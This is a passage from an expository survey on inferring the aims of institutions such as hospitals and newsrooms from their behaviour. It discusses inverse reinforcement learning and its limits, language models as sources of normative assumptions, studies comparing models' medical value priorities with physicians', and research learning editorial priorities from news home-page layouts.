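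Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Ignoring habit, suppose that freeing beds and preventing infection start out as equally likely aims. The discharge has probability 1 if the aim is preventing infection and probability q if it is freeing beds, where q is the chance that a hospital of this kind never checks how many beds are free. After the discharge, the probability that the aim is preventing infection is 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.95 if q is 0.05 but only about 0.56 if q is 0.8. Ten more discharges in half-empty weeks would not change either figure, because a hospital that never checks will discharge every time.

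An observer cannot work out q from the discharge record, because nobody can count a hospital's mistakes without knowing what it was trying to do. The observer has to start with some view of which aims are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and compare their result to David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

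Looking at how an agent reached its decision can help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. These aims are opposites, but calling makes sense for either, given what she believes. Someone who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner would know her aim. At the hospital, similar evidence might come from a discharge form that makes staff enter the number of free beds. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the labels mean what they appear to mean. The bed count may be on the form because an insurer once wanted it, and staff may type in any number.

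The theoretical position remains much the same. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes more recent theorems showing that an observer who knows an agent's goal can recover its beliefs from its behaviour. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient, and a hidden condition determines which of two treatments will work. An observer can work out how effective the agent thinks each treatment is by varying the probability of that condition and noting when the agent switches treatments. Similarly, an observer who knew that the hospital wanted only to prevent infection could work out how dangerous it thought its wards were from the point at which it began keeping patients. But Levine notes that when both the goal and the beliefs are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

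Researchers make progress by limiting the kinds of mistakes they allow for. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied language models playing three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Their method estimates both what a model values and its tendencies to discount the future, plan only one step ahead, choose inconsistently, lapse at random or repeat its last action. They warn that researchers who assume perfect maximisation would mistake such errors for preferences. Preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with standard choice tasks did so less consistently.

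That is encouraging, because an aim that someone really has should carry over to new situations. A method that allows for repetition might also recognise when a hospital is acting out of habit. But the list of permitted mistakes is a normative assumption. It excludes an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants. The researchers had good reason to exclude such an agent, but they did not get that reason from the players' moves.

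### Assumptions borrowed from human text

People routinely infer one another's aims and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong later proposed that language models have absorbed these assumptions from what people write. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice, noting that when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997, nobody thought he had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but recalled playing chess against a young daughter, trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. The sensible reading depends on context that the moves do not supply.

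Armstrong then told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a suboptimal queen move. The model said that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his opponent when she was his young daughter. Armstrong concluded that language models can avoid the impossibility result, provided that words such as "flourishing" have the same meaning in the model as they do for us.

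Engineers have applied this idea. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model's common sense to decide which features of a demonstration are irrelevant, so that the learned reward ignores them. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses expert behaviour to write the reward as computer code, which people can read and check. The tests included simulated physical control and tasks on Android phones. A benchmark can specify what counts as success in such tasks, but a hospital's purpose has no such specification.

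The chess example works because almost everyone who knows the context would give the same answer. People don't agree like this on why a hospital sends patients home on day three. Its managers may write that patients recover better at home, while a nurses' union writes that the hospital is short of beds, and a journalist that it is short of money. A language model learns from all these accounts. If most of its training text came from hospitals, it will probably adopt their stated view of themselves. If most of it was exposés, the model may adopt a cynical view, which the discharge record supports no better. Borrowed assumptions rule out absurd explanations, such as that the hospital wants full beds and always fails to fill them, but they don't settle which of the disputed explanations is right.

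Readers of Armstrong's post raised two other difficulties. One said that passages linking what people did to what they wanted are rare, and often inaccurate because goals are hard to describe. Such passages are probably common for institutions, since annual reports are full of them, but their writers have more reason to flatter their subject. Another reader tried the same prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version trained with human feedback gave Armstrong's results, while the original gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. The feedback may have added the assumptions, or it may only have taught the model to express what it already represented. The second explanation would fit Kwon's finding that intent was just as readable before such training. Either way, the developers' choice of feedback may influence which account a model gives of an institution.

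*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. People make the same mistake about one another, and the models' inferences from other people's choices correlated highly with human inferences. The models had therefore learned people's expectations of one another rather than their actual behaviour.

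An observer with this bias will tend to see purpose in routine. In the discharge example, this means setting q too low, so that one discharge from a half-empty hospital looks like strong evidence of concern about infection. Kerr's insurance company would look generous to this observer because its staff learned to pay doubtful claims, even though the company aimed to pay claims accurately.

One way to test for borrowed views would be to show a model the same discharge record twice, attributed first to a charity hospital and then to a profit-making chain, and then add the half-empty week to the record. If changing the hospital's name alters the inferred purpose more than adding that week does, the model is relying mainly on what people say about such hospitals.

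### Agents with known motives

Nobody can look up a real institution's purpose to check a model's answer. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by studying simulated agents whose motives they had chosen. They prompted a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to explore a text-based dungeon as one of 36 characters. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. They then tested whether neural networks could identify the characters from more than a million recorded steps.

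The networks identified the characters' motivation 98% to 100% of the time. For belief systems, the best network was right 34.0% of the time, against 11% for guessing, partly because the same act can follow from several beliefs. A good character may help a stranger out of compassion, a lawful one because the rules require it, and a neutral one to keep things in balance. Starace and Soule redesigned the dungeon so that situations testing the characters' values filled 81% of its squares instead of 30%, and recorded questions that the agents asked. In one type of network, accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

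The gap is like the one between knowing that a hospital wants to discharge patients quickly and knowing why. But the near-perfect score for motivations is less impressive than it looks. The researchers defined speed as taking as few actions as possible, which almost describes the behaviour itself. They also discarded episodes in which an agent did not act in character enough, but nobody can remove the inconsistent days from a real hospital's records. Finally, the networks received text as well as actions, and some of that text, such as a question about what a sceptre was worth, made an interest in wealth fairly obvious.

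When other language models played the characters, the networks' accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and to between 11% and 22% for beliefs. A method that has learned to infer one hospital's purposes might therefore fail at the next without anyone noticing. The low accuracy for beliefs does not establish that they can't be inferred from behaviour, since Starace and Soule could not tell whether the behaviour lacked the necessary information or their networks had failed to extract it. Tests on simulated agents can show that a method fails even when the answer is known and the data are plentiful, but not how often it would succeed with a hospital, because a hospital's aims, unlike those of the simulated characters, do not come from a one-paragraph prompt.

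Evil characters were easier to identify than good ones (43.0% versus 30.5% on average), perhaps because betrayal and theft have fewer innocent explanations than helping does. If this held for institutions, a purpose that led a hospital to harm its patients would be easier to detect than its mix of reasons for treating them well. However, the pattern may come from Llama's safety training, which could make its evil characters behave oddly. For example, one evil character was invited to take part in abusing prisoners and instead reported the abuse to the authorities.

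### Whether there is one purpose to find

So far we have assumed that the agent has a single reward, even if nobody could identify it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether this describes even one person well, because a person's values may be impossible to measure on a common scale and their preferences may form only as they choose. An institution is harder still to describe this way because several people decide together.

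Suppose a three-member committee reviews the day-three rule. All three agree that the rule is worth keeping if it frees beds the hospital needs or protects patients from infection, and not otherwise. They disagree about what it does.

| Member | Frees needed beds? | Prevents infection? | Keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed manager | Yes | No | Yes |
| Infection specialist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Geriatrician | No | No | No |
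| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The committee keeps the rule by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each reason for keeping it. The committee's positions are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent. If someone asked what the rule is for, the committee could not give an answer that most of its members believe.

Suppose the committee also votes on individual patients. In the half-empty week, the bed manager no longer sees a reason to discharge and sides with the geriatrician, so the patient stays. When there is an outbreak at the care home, the infection specialist changes sides and the patient also stays. The committee therefore discharges patients only when discharge would both free a needed bed and prevent infection. Inverse reinforcement learning could recover exactly this purpose and predict every decision correctly, but the purpose would fail a test of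 recognition by practitioners because none of the three members holds it.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They set three conditions for any procedure that turns members' judgements on connected questions into group judgements. The procedure must accept every combination of individually rational opinions, give no member special weight, and treat all questions alike, with the group's answer to each depending only on the members' answers to that question. No procedure that meets these conditions can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything they logically imply.

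The theorem guarantees a problem for only some combinations of opinion, so it does not show that institutions have no purposes. A hospital whose staff broadly agree can still have a purpose in the ordinary sense. List and Pettit also describe how groups avoid the problem by relaxing one of the theorem's requirements. What an observer can infer about a group depends on which requirement it relaxes.

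If one person has the final say, the decisions reveal that person's aims. Perrow's hospital, where control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators, would have needed a new analysis after each change. If the members' opinions line up on a single scale, for example from favouring short stays to favouring long ones, majority votes will match the views of the member in the middle. A committee can also vote on the reasons and let the decision follow from them, so its minutes are a fair guide to its purpose. The imaginary committee would then have to abolish its rule, because a majority rejects each reason for it. Or a committee can act only on what everyone accepts, but this leaves many questions unanswered, and on those there is no shared purpose for a model to find.

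Inconsistency can also build up over time. In List and Pettit's example, a political party decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A hospital might similarly vote for shorter stays in the winter, for fewer readmissions in the spring, and against paying for home nursing in the autumn, with a different majority each time. A model given only the three decisions will look for one aim that explains them all, and with enough ingenuity it will find one. If it also has the names and votes, it can identify the different majorities behind the decisions.

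## Hospitals: measuring values from clinical decisions

Hospitals keep enormous records of their decisions but seldom record who made them or how each person voted. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), a German translation of a 1967 chapter on "good" reasons for "bad" clinic records, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described trying to learn from such files how a psychiatric clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. In the 661 cases his team examined, the files nearly always gave the patient's sex and usually their age, but only 39% gave an occupation and 35% gave education. They usually showed what the intake conference had decided, but half did not show who had been in charge of it, and the team gave up trying to find out who had attended. When the clinic had turned someone away, the reason was missing about a fifth of the time.

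Some of these gaps arose because the information took time to collect and might never be needed. Anyone can note a patient's sex at a glance, for example, but a job history takes longer. Frank entries could also harm a career or the clinic. But Garfinkel thought that more money or firmer managers would not have produced the records the researchers wanted, because the staff kept files for a different use. Any trained reader can work out the state of a loan from its repayment record. The clinic's staff instead collected material they could use later, if challenged, to show that they had treated the patient properly, and the files were good enough for that.

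Garfinkel compared the entries to remarks addressed to someone who already knows what the conversation is about. To read them correctly, staff drew on what they knew about the people involved, how the clinic worked and their shared history. An outsider, such as a language model, would already need the understanding it hoped to get from the files. People who write records with a possible inquiry in mind will also tend to justify decisions by the clinic's official goals, so a model may infer the stated justification rather than the actual purpose.

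Electronic records still have gaps. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* traces some of them to staff who feel uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances, and to forms that lack standard fields for the answers. The records are also most complete for the sickest patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetics and found that those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. A model that learned a hospital's values from its most complete records would learn mainly how the hospital treats seriously ill people.

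Doctors' actions can reveal judgements that they never write down. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see how well 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. The researchers also compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

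Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85% survived, compared with 91% to 93% of those with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely test anyone in the middle of the night unless they are already worried. The time of a test therefore reflects some of the doctor's experience and intuition. Agniel and colleagues point out that the record seldom contains these in any other form.

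This is good evidence that records contain some tacit knowledge, but the hour shows only that a doctor was worried, not what the hospital was trying to achieve. Timing also depends on clinic hours and staff schedules, and the researchers warned that a model built on their data might be useful only at the same two hospitals. Payment affects records too. The researchers cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. An analyst who saw only the diagnoses might have concluded that the clinics had begun to care more about mental health.

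### Fifty dilemmas and four values

Researchers can avoid many of these gaps by giving everyone the same invented cases. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 medical dilemmas and a method for inferring values from the choices people make in them. It uses four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating people fairly and sharing resources fairly). These principles often conflict and are deliberately left unranked, so doctors have to set their own priorities.

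The language model GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, for instance because medical evidence settled the question or because the dilemma was contrived. They edited almost half of the rest. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The doctor has to choose between continuing intensive care and giving only comfort care.

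Each option has a tag for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first option's gives a difference Δ(v) between −2 and 2 for each value v. The method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w(v) × Δ(v),

where p is the probability of choosing the first option and w(v) is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the value v. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when both options are equally likely and negative when the second is more likely. The sign Σ means that the four products are added together.

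Suppose a man in alcohol withdrawal wants to go home. The first option is to keep him overnight in the last monitored bed, and the second is to let him leave. Keeping him violates his autonomy and letting him leave promotes it, so the difference is −2. Keeping him promotes his medical interests (+1), letting him leave exposes him to harm (+1), and keeping him takes a bed from somebody who may need it more (−1). For a doctor whose weights are 1.0 for autonomy, 0.6 for beneficence, 0.3 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for justice, the log-odds are

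(1.0 × −2) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = −1.3.

The probability is 1/(1 + e^1.3), so this doctor would keep the man about 21% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues did the reverse, inferring weights from choices. This requires more than one case, because a doctor who cared only about autonomy, with a weight of 0.65, would also keep the man 21% of the time. Only cases with other combinations of values would distinguish the two doctors. The formula is a form of the noisy rationality described in the previous section, so it too can mislead when people's mistakes are systematic.

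The last step converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The researchers calibrated this conversion on 500 simulated decision-makers whose true weights they knew, but it can exaggerate the differences between weights. The invented doctor's profile would be 75% autonomy and 16% beneficence, although the autonomy weight is less than twice the beneficence weight.

### How the models compared with the physicians

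Twenty-five American physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, answered each case once. Twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026.

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes, and one pair of physicians made the same choice in only 38% of cases. Each model, however, nearly always gave the same answer to repeats of the same case. In about 80% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. In three models that the researchers tested further, rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of answers. Reversing the values in a case, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%.

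Each physician was asked only once, so a single physician might be just as consistent as a model. Consistency matters more in a model because it may advise more people. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but if a hospital relies on one model, all its patients get advice that reflects the same priorities.

A statistical test rejected equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. This difference does not show that models have firmer priorities than physicians, because the test had 500 answers from each model and only 50 from each physician. A model's ten answers to a case are also almost identical, so they contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

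The table gives some of the profiles as rounded percentages.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians, pooled | 44 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
| Physician with most weight on autonomy | 81 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Physician with least weight on autonomy | 17 | 55 | 13 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 36 | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 22 | 53 | 5 |
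| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12 | 69 | 13 | 6 |

Chandak and colleagues compared each model's distance from the physicians' pooled profile with individual physicians' distances from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covered 95% of physicians, and Gemini 3 Pro was closest to the pooled profile. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of between 6% and 13%. Half of the 12 models gave autonomy less weight than any of the 25 physicians did, so low weight on autonomy was more common than the overall distances suggest.

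The physicians and GPT-5.2 differ less in their choices than the percentages suggest. When one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence, and nothing else differs, the formula and the profiles together imply that the physicians would choose autonomy about 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 35%. But GPT-5.2 usually makes the same choice each time it is given the same case, so the 35% is better read as the share of such cases in which it chooses autonomy. Something that the four tags leave out, perhaps a detail of the illness, must determine which cases those are.

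A model's profile can also change between versions. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the weight on autonomy had doubled to 12%, just enough to bring the model within the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation had also changed in 6 of the 50 cases. Newer models have since appeared, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### Disagreement about the tags

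All these results depend on the tags. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average, although all eight had helped to write or approve the cases. In 83% of disagreements, they differed over whether an option affected a value at all. In the rest, one physician thought the option promoted the value and the other thought it violated the value.

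The researchers then replaced each tag when a majority of the annotators preferred a different one, and recalculated the profiles. This changed only 38 of the 400 tags, partly because they kept the original whenever there was no majority. Even so, the highest-ranked value changed for 6 of the 12 models, and only two models kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was much more stable, probably because a doubtful tag affects the profiles of both models and physicians.

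VALUEPRISM is therefore better at detecting that a model's priorities differ from physicians' than at naming the priorities of either. This is a serious limitation for identifying an institution's purpose. The tags are a normative assumption about what counts as pursuing each value, and here experts could not agree on them even for short cases written to make the conflict clear. A hospital's staff would probably find it even harder to agree on whether a discharge rule promotes patients' interests or only the hospital's finances.

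### Acknowledging a value without acting on it

The models' explanations were more even-handed than their choices. On average, they mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, before recommending one side. A thoughtful doctor may also consider both sides and reach the same conclusion every time, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it makes a model's explanation poor evidence of its priorities. Chandak and colleagues note that physicians' stated priorities also differ from their bedside decisions.

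*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how language models respond when patients state their values. Basu gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease, based on notes from the care of patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each case included either one of twelve patient statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or no stated preference. The models recommended a treatment, rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values.

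The models reported acknowledging the statements every time, but a statement moved a model's rating by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but that shift is four points, so the range should be 13% to 27%, which matches the paper's own index.

A model may take a patient's preferences into account and still change its advice only slightly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro began with an average rating of 2, so they could become only one point more cautious, and some preferences should not change the treatment much. The direction of the change is more informative. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether treatment should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's advice always moved in the predicted direction, GPT-5.2's and Claude's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini's did so 63% of the time.

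The study used only two cases and ran each combination once, so it can't establish how large the gap is in general. The models also rated their own advice, and no clinician checked the ratings. However, the result fits Kwon's finding that models can represent what someone wants without acting on it. It also fits another of Basu's results, that GPT-5.2's advice became slightly less responsive when it was told to list the patient's values before reasoning. Making it score each treatment against several criteria did better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

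A hospital will learn little by asking a model whether it respects patients' wishes. The response gives the model's professed norm, the standard stated in its answer. To find the revealed norm, the standard that best explains the model's behavior, the hospital would have to vary the patient's wishes and see whether the model's advice changes.

### From a doctor's values to a hospital's purpose

Even a perfect profile of every doctor in a hospital would not describe the hospital's values, because a group's decisions may follow a pattern that none of its members would endorse, as the committee in the previous section showed. The 25 physicians in the VALUEPRISM study answered alone, with no colleagues to persuade, no ethics committee and no shortage of beds beyond what a case described. Pooling their votes gives an average of their individual judgments.

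The cases also deliberately exclude much of what a hospital does. In the case of the premature baby, hospital policy and state law permit either course, and neither a transfer nor a trial period is feasible. This makes the doctor's values easier to isolate, but hospitals often influence care by ruling out options before a doctor has to choose. A hospital decides how many intensive care beds to open, which patients to accept from elsewhere and who can overrule whom. Two hospitals whose doctors have identical values could treat the same baby differently because only one has a free cot.

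The four principles also leave out solvency, teaching, research and reputation. If a hospital sent patients home early to save money, the method would attribute its choices to some mixture of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, because those are the only values it measures. Basu distinguishes values that concern individual care from allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and the business model. An institution's operative goals are often allocative, but the preferences in Basu's experiment were mostly about individual care. Nurses' values matter as well as doctors'. *NurValues* (Yao, 2026) tested 23 models on the values of nursing and found that they had the most difficulty with justice, the principle closest to questions of allocation.

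Data from whole hospitals would help to separate the institution's influence from the doctor's. Chandak and colleagues fitted one version of their formula in which each decision-maker's weights are a group average plus a personal deviation. They grouped decision-makers into physicians and models, but an analyst could group them by hospital. Doctors who work at more than one hospital would be especially informative. If the same doctors admit comparable patients 60% of the time at one hospital and 40% at another, their personal values cannot explain the difference, which is about 0.8 in log-odds.

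A pattern in doctors' decisions could come from a purpose, a shortage or a habit. To narrow this down, an analyst would need to know what else the doctors could have done, how many beds were free, what each option would have cost the hospital and who had the final say. Ordinary records often omit this information, as Garfinkel's team found when it tried to learn who had made the clinic's decisions. Changes over time would also help. If admissions fell when an insurer cut its payments, while beds and patients stayed the same, that would suggest a concern with money that no set of ethical dilemmas would have revealed.

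Patient records omit some of the most revealing decisions, because a record begins only when someone becomes a patient. A complete set of Ravenswood's files might show how its doctors treated Christopher Sercye after the police officer wheeled him in, but it would probably contain nothing about the half hour before, when the staff were deciding whether they were responsible for treating him.

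## Newsrooms: learning editorial priorities from home pages

A newspaper's decisions are easier to observe than a hospital's, because the paper publishes the results. Anyone can see which stories ran and which the editors put at the top of the page. The editors' reasons are harder to find, and newsrooms have a motive for leaving some of them unwritten.

Breed (1955), in *Social Control in the Newsroom*, asked how reporters learn a paper's "policy", meaning its consistent slant on subjects such as politics, business and labour. Breed had worked on newspapers and interviewed about 120 newsmen, mostly at middle-sized papers in the north-eastern United States. Editors slanted the news by leaving things out, choosing some stories over others, or putting an unwelcome one on an inside page, but almost never by lying. Policy often conflicted with journalism's ethical norms, so no executive wanted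 to be caught ordering anyone to follow it, and it remained an unwritten purpose. Of 72 reporters and other staff, 42 were more liberal than their publisher's policy, yet they usually followed it. All but the newest staff knew what the policy was. They said that nobody had told them how to slant a story and that they had learned "by osmosis".

Breed identified the signals behind this osmosis. Some of them leave text that a model could read.

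| Signal | Example from the interviews | Text available to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | A southern paper treated Republicans differently from Democrats | The published archive |
| Edited copy | An editor kept striking out the same kind of material | Drafts and edits, if the newsroom keeps them |
| Reprimands | A boss disliked a series on hotels that discriminated against Jews, and it never appeared | Usually none, except perhaps the unpublished draft |
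| Gossip | Reporters met over a beer to criticise their editors | None, or private messages |
| News conferences | Executives discussed how to shape a story and left some things unsaid | Minutes at best |
| Watching executives | A publisher sounded alarmed when the Democrats won in 1948 | Staff newsletters and public affiliations |

A model trained on a newspaper's archive sees all the published stories and could learn to imitate their slant, much as new reporters did when they modelled their work on stories already in the paper. But the archive does not record stories that nobody pursued. One reporter heard that a union was about to strike and kept following the story until the boss said something. The reporter "took the hint", and the paper lost the story. A model would find little news about the strike in the archive.

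Even a complete record of edits could mislead, because when a story that went against policy did reach the desk, editors changed it and blamed a lack of time or space. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) describes a study from the same period in which David Manning White had a newspaper editor in Peoria, Illinois, write down a reason for each choice among the stories that arrived by wire. Of the 910 reasons the editor gave for choosing between reports of the same event, 640 concerned lack of space. Lack of space explains why the editor had to drop some reports, but not why the editor dropped one and kept another.

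White had once been in a similar position while working on a copy desk, where he shortened the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative, for several weeks before the managing editor noticed. White replied that Pegler's language would offend readers, and pointed to a line about the Catholic Church. He later recognised that his own liberal politics had undoubtedly played a part. A model that had only the cuts and White's explanation would have concluded that he was protecting readers.

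### What newsrooms have in common

Much news has nothing to do with policy in Breed's sense. The most useful guide to this kind of news is research on news values, the features that make editors treat an event as news, such as relevance, timeliness and unexpectedness. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed a set of news values in 1965, and Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised it in 2001 and 2017.

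Research on news values gives a model a reasonable prior, because the values are written down and many newsrooms share them. A newsroom's distinctive priorities should then show up as departures from the common pattern. However, news values describe stories and don't explain why a newsroom publishes them. An editor may run a story about an unexpected event because voters need to know about it or because they will click on it.

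Journalists may not separate choosing important stories from choosing popular ones. *Rewrite the News* (2026) reports on interviews with journalists at Slovenia's national news agency, who choose foreign stories by professional judgement, without documented criteria. They develop that judgement from experience in the industry, subscribers' feedback and analyses of which articles other Slovenian media use. An editor trained in this way may favour popular stories while sincerely believing that they are choosing the ones that matter.

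### Learning from the layout

*NewsHomepages* (Welsh, Kaz and colleagues, 2025) used the layout of home pages to study editors' priorities. Volunteers and researchers had saved the home pages of 3,489 news sites twice a day between 2019 and 2024, producing 363,340 snapshots. The researchers treated an article's size and position as signs of how important the editors thought it was. They first trained a vision model to find where each article began and ended on the page. On the most difficult pages, it got 90% of the articles right, compared with 61% for a method that relied on the page's code.

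They then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict which of two neighbouring articles the editors had favoured, given the text of both as it appeared on the page. They removed dates and reporters' names so that the model could not simply learn which reporters the editors preferred. For the New York Times, they used 74,857 pairs for training and 18,715 for testing.

The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often the model's positive predictions are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. The model scored 93.1 out of 100 when the favoured article was the larger one, and 75.2 when the researchers combined size with position.

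The first version of the paper compared these predictions only with the layout. The revised version, *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (Spangher, Vu and colleagues, 2025), added a check in which three professional journalists, one formerly at the Times, judged 100 pairs of Times articles.

| Sign of importance | F1 against the layout | F1 against the journalists |
|---|---|---|
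| Size | 93.1 | 31.1 |
| Position | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| Size and position combined | 75.2 | 70.4 |

Size was the easiest sign to predict but the worst guide to what journalists thought important. It may depend on whether a story comes with a picture, or on the page's template, and a model can learn these patterns without learning anything about news. The journalists agreed with one another only moderately (0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the combined score of 70.4 is fairly good. But they were judging the articles for themselves, and nobody asked the editors who had laid out those pages.

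Results varied widely across outlets. With size and position combined, the model scored 80.9 for the Daily Climate, 67.8 for the Denver Post, 48.0 for the Wall Street Journal, 22.8 for Breitbart and 17.5 for Ars Technica. More training data did not reliably help. The Breitbart model was right 68.9% of the time, but its other published figures imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right at least 68% of the time. An outlet with a poor score may still have priorities that its layout doesn't express, for instance because much of the page is a feed that lists the latest stories first.

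### Agreement between outlets and a test outside the news

Welsh and colleagues next compared nine outlets from across the political spectrum. Each outlet's model sorted the same lists of 1,000 articles, and the researchers measured how similar the orders were. The models for Breitbart, on the right, and Mother Jones, on the left, produced more similar orders than most pairs, although the two outlets cover different topics. The revised version instead reports a surprising similarity between Fox News and Mother Jones.

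If political opponents rank news alike, their policies may affect which stories they run and how they word them more than which they put at the top. However, the models for Breitbart and Fox News (which scored 38.6) were among the weakest, and they might agree for reasons that don't reflect the newsrooms' priorities, such as a learned preference for longer headlines. The researchers also matched the articles by topic, which removes one of the main ways a newsroom can express its policy.

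They then applied the models to a list of policies from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which covered ten years and had not been laid out by a news editor. Each outlet's model ranked the policies, and GPT-4 summarised each model's top ten. The Weather Channel's model favoured environmental policies and emergency response, while Fox News's favoured public safety and education. When the researchers showed the results to 100 journalists, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system.

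This is evidence that the rankings could be useful, but not that they match what editors at those outlets would choose. The researchers acknowledge that they had no editor's ranking to compare them with, so they could not conclusively measure how well the models transferred. They add that some selections seemed random. The Weather Channel's results could also come from a model that had learned only that its home page contains a lot of weather coverage.

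Learning a topic is not necessarily a failure, though. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied home pages again, removing clues unrelated to editorial judgement. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen favoured article above a randomly chosen one that was not, so guessing gives 0.5. The score on their first dataset was 0.989, partly because some outlets had far more articles labelled as prominent than others, so recognising the outlet was enough for a good guess. After they removed such clues and balanced the topics, the score fell to about 0.75. After further cleaning, it was about 0.65 for pairs of articles on the same page.

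Balancing the topics made the most difference. Breaking news and disasters tend to appear at the top of a page and lifestyle stories at the bottom. Controlling for topic helps researchers study how editors choose between similar stories, but putting disasters above lifestyle stories also reflects a newsroom's purpose. The lower figure therefore understates how much of an outlet's priorities a model can learn from its home page.

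People asked to explain placements could account for 69% to 90% of them with familiar news values such as timeliness, impact, proximity and conflict. Spangher, Huang and colleagues conclude that editors' priorities can largely be put into words, even though their own models captured only some of them. This may be too optimistic, because explaining a placement is easier than predicting it, and with a list of four values, someone could often have justified the opposite order. A better test would be to have people write down an outlet's priorities and see whether somebody else could use them to arrange a new page.

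### Public importance or traffic

The models learn how editors tend to rank stories, but that ranking, like the hospital's discharges, could serve more than one purpose. Editors might place a flood above a celebrity's divorce to inform the public, or because they expect more people to click on the flood story. Welsh and colleagues note that their data do not include audience figures, editorial mandates or journalistic ethics, all of which may influence a layout.

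It is easy to read a purpose into home-page placement without noticing. Spangher, Huang and colleagues once described placement as "engagement-driven", but later corrected this because the labels recorded only where articles appeared.

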